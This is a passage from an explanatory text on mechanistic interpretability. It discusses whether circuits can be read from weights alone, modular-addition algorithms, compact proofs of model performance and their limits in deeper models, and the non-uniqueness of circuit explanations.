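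("Without data" here means without data after training, since training data shaped the weights in the first place.)

The first premise is true, but what a circuit does can be fixed by the weights without being readable from them. In principle, anyone with the weights could run the model on every possible input and list the outputs. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and even a complete list would not explain what the circuit does.

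A readable account has to be far shorter than the list. To write one, a researcher needs units in which to describe the computation, and has to leave out whatever doesn't matter. Suppose a network computes

$$y = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 10).$$

If $x_1$ counts the letters in words of at most eight letters, the second term is always zero, and "the network copies $x_2$" is a complete description. That description is wrong if words of more than ten letters occur. We can read the exact condition ($x_1$ above 10) from the weights, but not whether any input ever meets it.

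Reading the parts separately can also mislead. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* correctly continues ACETYLCHOLIN with "E", although none of its three paths scores "E" highest. The top-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct path (including the effect of position), "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" scores highest overall because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

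### Where data come back in

The table shows what data do in some of the methods covered so far.

| Method | Do data choose the units? | Do data rank the connections? | Do data test the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weights sorted by size | yes, in training the transcoder | no | no |
| TWERA | yes, in training the transcoder | yes | no |
| Helpfulness | yes for features, no for tokens | yes | yes, through the change in loss |
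| Static QK strength | yes, in the decomposition | only by supplying the sign | no |
| Causal importance | yes, it guides the decomposition | yes, it selects parts for each input | yes, through masks |
| Task pruning in weight-sparse models | no, they are the model's own | yes, it selects nodes for one task | yes, on that task |
| OV tables scored for a relation | no, they are tokens | a list of word pairs, but no text | yes, in a separate check |
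| Eigenvectors of a bilinear image classifier | no | no | yes, through accuracy on images |

Using data to rank connections weakens the argument that weights alone can show what a circuit does, because a different collection of text could give a different ranking. Testing a claim on data doesn't weaken the argument, because a reading of the weights can be correct before anyone tests it. The choice of units matters most, because a transcoder trained on different text could have different features. The virtual weight between two transcoder features follows from algebra, but it can't be calculated if the transcoder doesn't have those features.

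Data play the smallest role in the last row, because the output classes supply the directions to study and the nonlinearity is a simple product.

### Modular addition

Researchers have come closest to a complete reading of the weights with networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It learned to add the remaining pairs too, and the researchers worked out how it computes the sums.

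With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the network does the following for a few frequencies $k$:

1. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which places it on a circle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

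The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5, an answer off by 8 would score about 1.4, and an answer off by 1 would score about −2.

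Much of this is visible in the weights. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, shows that the embedding matrix uses only six frequencies significantly. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines of the five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55% of its size. For the MLP in between, though, Nanda and colleagues ran the model on all 12,769 pairs and found that the predicted waves explained 93–98% of the variance in its activations. Replacing the model's logits with the formula lowered the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

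This explanation is global, and its range is not in doubt because the researchers could list every input. They also relied partly on that list to reach the explanation.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that reading only the embeddings would not have identified the algorithm. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. Both place the numbers on circles. One, with ordinary attention, adds the angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other always attends equally to both numbers, and uses what they call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction. For a single frequency, the scores are

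$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Because of the extra factor, a circle fails on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A real network compensates by using several circles, which fail on different pairs. The Pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

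Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by running the networks and checking whether the correct answer's score depended on $a - b$. The weights determine every score, so they contain the same information, but nobody had yet found a way to read it from them.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes two-layer networks and attributes the emergence of these waves during training from random weights to a "lottery ticket mechanism". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits. If that is right, whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two mechanisms depends on how much detail the description includes.

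### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A *compact proof* uses an explanation of a model to guarantee a minimum level of performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

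The proofs have two components. A computation $C$ takes the weights and returns a number. A mathematical argument then shows that, for every possible setting of the weights,

$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{true accuracy}.$$

To get a guarantee for one model, a researcher runs $C$ on its weights. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation this takes. If the explanation is mistaken, the bound will be low but still true.

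The simplest choice of $C$ runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. For a particular wrong answer, let $m_j$ be the lead that the correct answer would have over it if the head attended only to position $j$, including the direct path. With $s_j$ for the attention score, the correct answer's actual lead is

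$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} m_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the correct answer beats the wrong one whenever the numerator is positive, and the numerator is a sum with one term per position. Take the input 60, 12, 35, 20, ignore the order of the first three numbers, and write $T_{60}$ for the term from 60, and so on. Suppose the model is right on 60, 12, 12, 20 and on 60, 35, 35, 20. Then

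$$T_{60} + 2T_{12} + T_{20} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad T_{60} + 2T_{35} + T_{20} > 0.$$

Averaging the two gives $T_{60} + T_{12} + T_{35} + T_{20} > 0$, so the model is also right on the original input. The computation therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It accounts for position by assuming the worst order.

Still shorter proofs bound parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst value of each, so they don't have to go through every combination of three numbers. The table gives averages over 151 models trained from different random seeds.

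| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 0.999 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Bound parts separately, with the averaging trick below | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Bound parts separately, without it | 2 million | 0.349 |

The bound falls because it adds the worst value of each part, and those values may not be able to occur together. Suppose a score is $f(y) + g(y, z)$, where $f$ is 0 for $y=1$ and 10 for $y=2$, while $g$ is between 9 and 11 for $y=1$ and between −1 and 1 for $y=2$. The score is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of −1. Since $g$ depends mostly on $y$, a researcher can move its average for each $y$ (10 or 0) into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the rest of $g$ is at least −1, so the bound is 9. The researcher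 has to know what each part depends on to use this trick, so a better explanation can improve the bound without more computation.

Gross and colleagues found their explanation with ordinary methods, including plots and removal experiments, but $C$ uses only the weights. The guarantee still depends on an input distribution, here one where all inputs are equally likely. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so the model could fail on all of them and still satisfy a bound of 0.953. The guarantee would therefore be useless to someone who used the model only on those numbers.

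*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare explanations of networks that combine elements of mathematical groups, a task that generalizes modular addition. Its own explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did, and the paper argues that those were incomplete.

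### Why the guarantees weaken in larger models

In the models that pick the largest number, the matrix of attention scores is almost rank one. Its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest, so a rank-one approximation has little error. But this matrix is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting guarantee was trivial.

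More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the error bound after layer $\ell$ as

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell,$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the new error at that layer and $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can triple earlier errors, the bound is 0.13 after three layers and about 295 after ten. The actual error may stay small because most errors don't point in the direction that a layer magnifies most. A proof can use this only if someone can show it from the weights. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

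MLPs are a further obstacle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended compact proofs to the MLP that Nanda and colleagues had treated as a black box, using networks of the Pizza type. Almost every neuron responds to one main frequency. Each neuron has an angle $\phi$ at which it reads its input, and it writes its output at an angle of about $2\phi$. The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their outputs approximates an integral, as if each neuron supplied one thin rectangle under a curve:

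$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right] \cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Yip and colleagues could then use the neurons' angles and weights to bound the MLP's error for all inputs at once. The upper bound on the relative error is 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the true error is 0.03 to 0.05. These bounds are informative because they are below 1, but they are loose even for a network this small.

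They also found that the Clock formula fits the complete network's scores better than the Pizza formula does, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, although the network mainly uses the Pizza algorithm. The neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the main one, and this response fills in the blind spots. Fitting formulas to the outputs would therefore have suggested the wrong algorithm.

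Gross and colleagues had to write proofs for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes automating this with a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof approximates each layer by handling features one at a time, and the remaining error measures how much the features interact. For a small language model trained on children's stories, the method gives informative bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

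Training with a penalty on interactions improves the approximation. In one ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of the second layer preserved 10% of the performance recovered by all the features. With the penalty, it preserved 63%. But even reconstructions that use all the features get worse with depth, recovering over 0.9 of the layer's contribution in the first layer and only 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder also has to be trained on text, so its features again come from data.

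### One network, many explanations

Even complete knowledge of a network's weights and inputs may not single out one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

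They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. It is an OR gate if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. Each neuron's label must also be consistent with those of its neighbours, which rules out many combinations, but an average of 536 labellings per circuit remained.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that responded to interventions as expected under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Wider networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

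These counts depend on a lenient standard. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and Drori's circuit for a nonsense task would come close to passing too. Requiring the other parts to be removable in any combination, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, would probably eliminate many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues themselves recommend stricter criteria, but report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They acknowledge that tiny networks may not be representative, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in large ones.

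The result challenges the argument's second premise, that there is a single fact about how a model produces its outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues are also cautious here, noting that one would have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and judge explanations by whether they help researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. But two explanations of a network can make the same predictions for every input tested so far and different predictions about an intervention, so researchers can't treat them as interchangeable without further tests.

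### Connections that are idle in training

A connection that never affects the output in training may still do so later. Suppose one feature detects chess notation and another detects recipes, and no training text contains both. Each connects weakly to a third feature, which detects auction catalogues and promotes the word "lot". The virtual weights are 1 from the chess feature and 1.5 from the recipe feature, and the auction feature activates when its input exceeds 2.

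| Text | Chess feature | Recipe feature | Input to auction feature | Auction feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess article | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Cookbook | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | no |
| Recipe for a chess-themed cake | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | yes |

If auction catalogues never mention chess or recipes, the chess and auction features are never active together in training, so the connection between them has a TWERA of zero. The connection's helpfulness is also zero, because removing it never changes an output. A researcher would therefore classify it as interference and delete it. The remaining account would wrongly predict that the auction feature stays inactive on the cake recipe, while the full set of weights correctly predicts that it activates.

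So whether a weight counts as "interference" depends on the distribution of text. For example, the harmful connection between "IN" and "utions" would help in a collection of texts where "utions" often followed "IN". Deleting idle connections could also remove what people who study adversarial examples are looking for.

An account that depends on a distribution can still be general across prompts. McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression explains most of one head's effect across ordinary web text, including text nobody has read. It is a global explanation for web text and would be misleading only if someone applied it to a different kind of input without checking.

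The weights also make such checks easier. To extend an account from web text to medical records, a researcher could keep the virtual weights and recalculate only the statistics that rank them, provided the transcoder still reproduces the model well there. In the chess example, a single text that activates both features would give the idle connection a score above zero.
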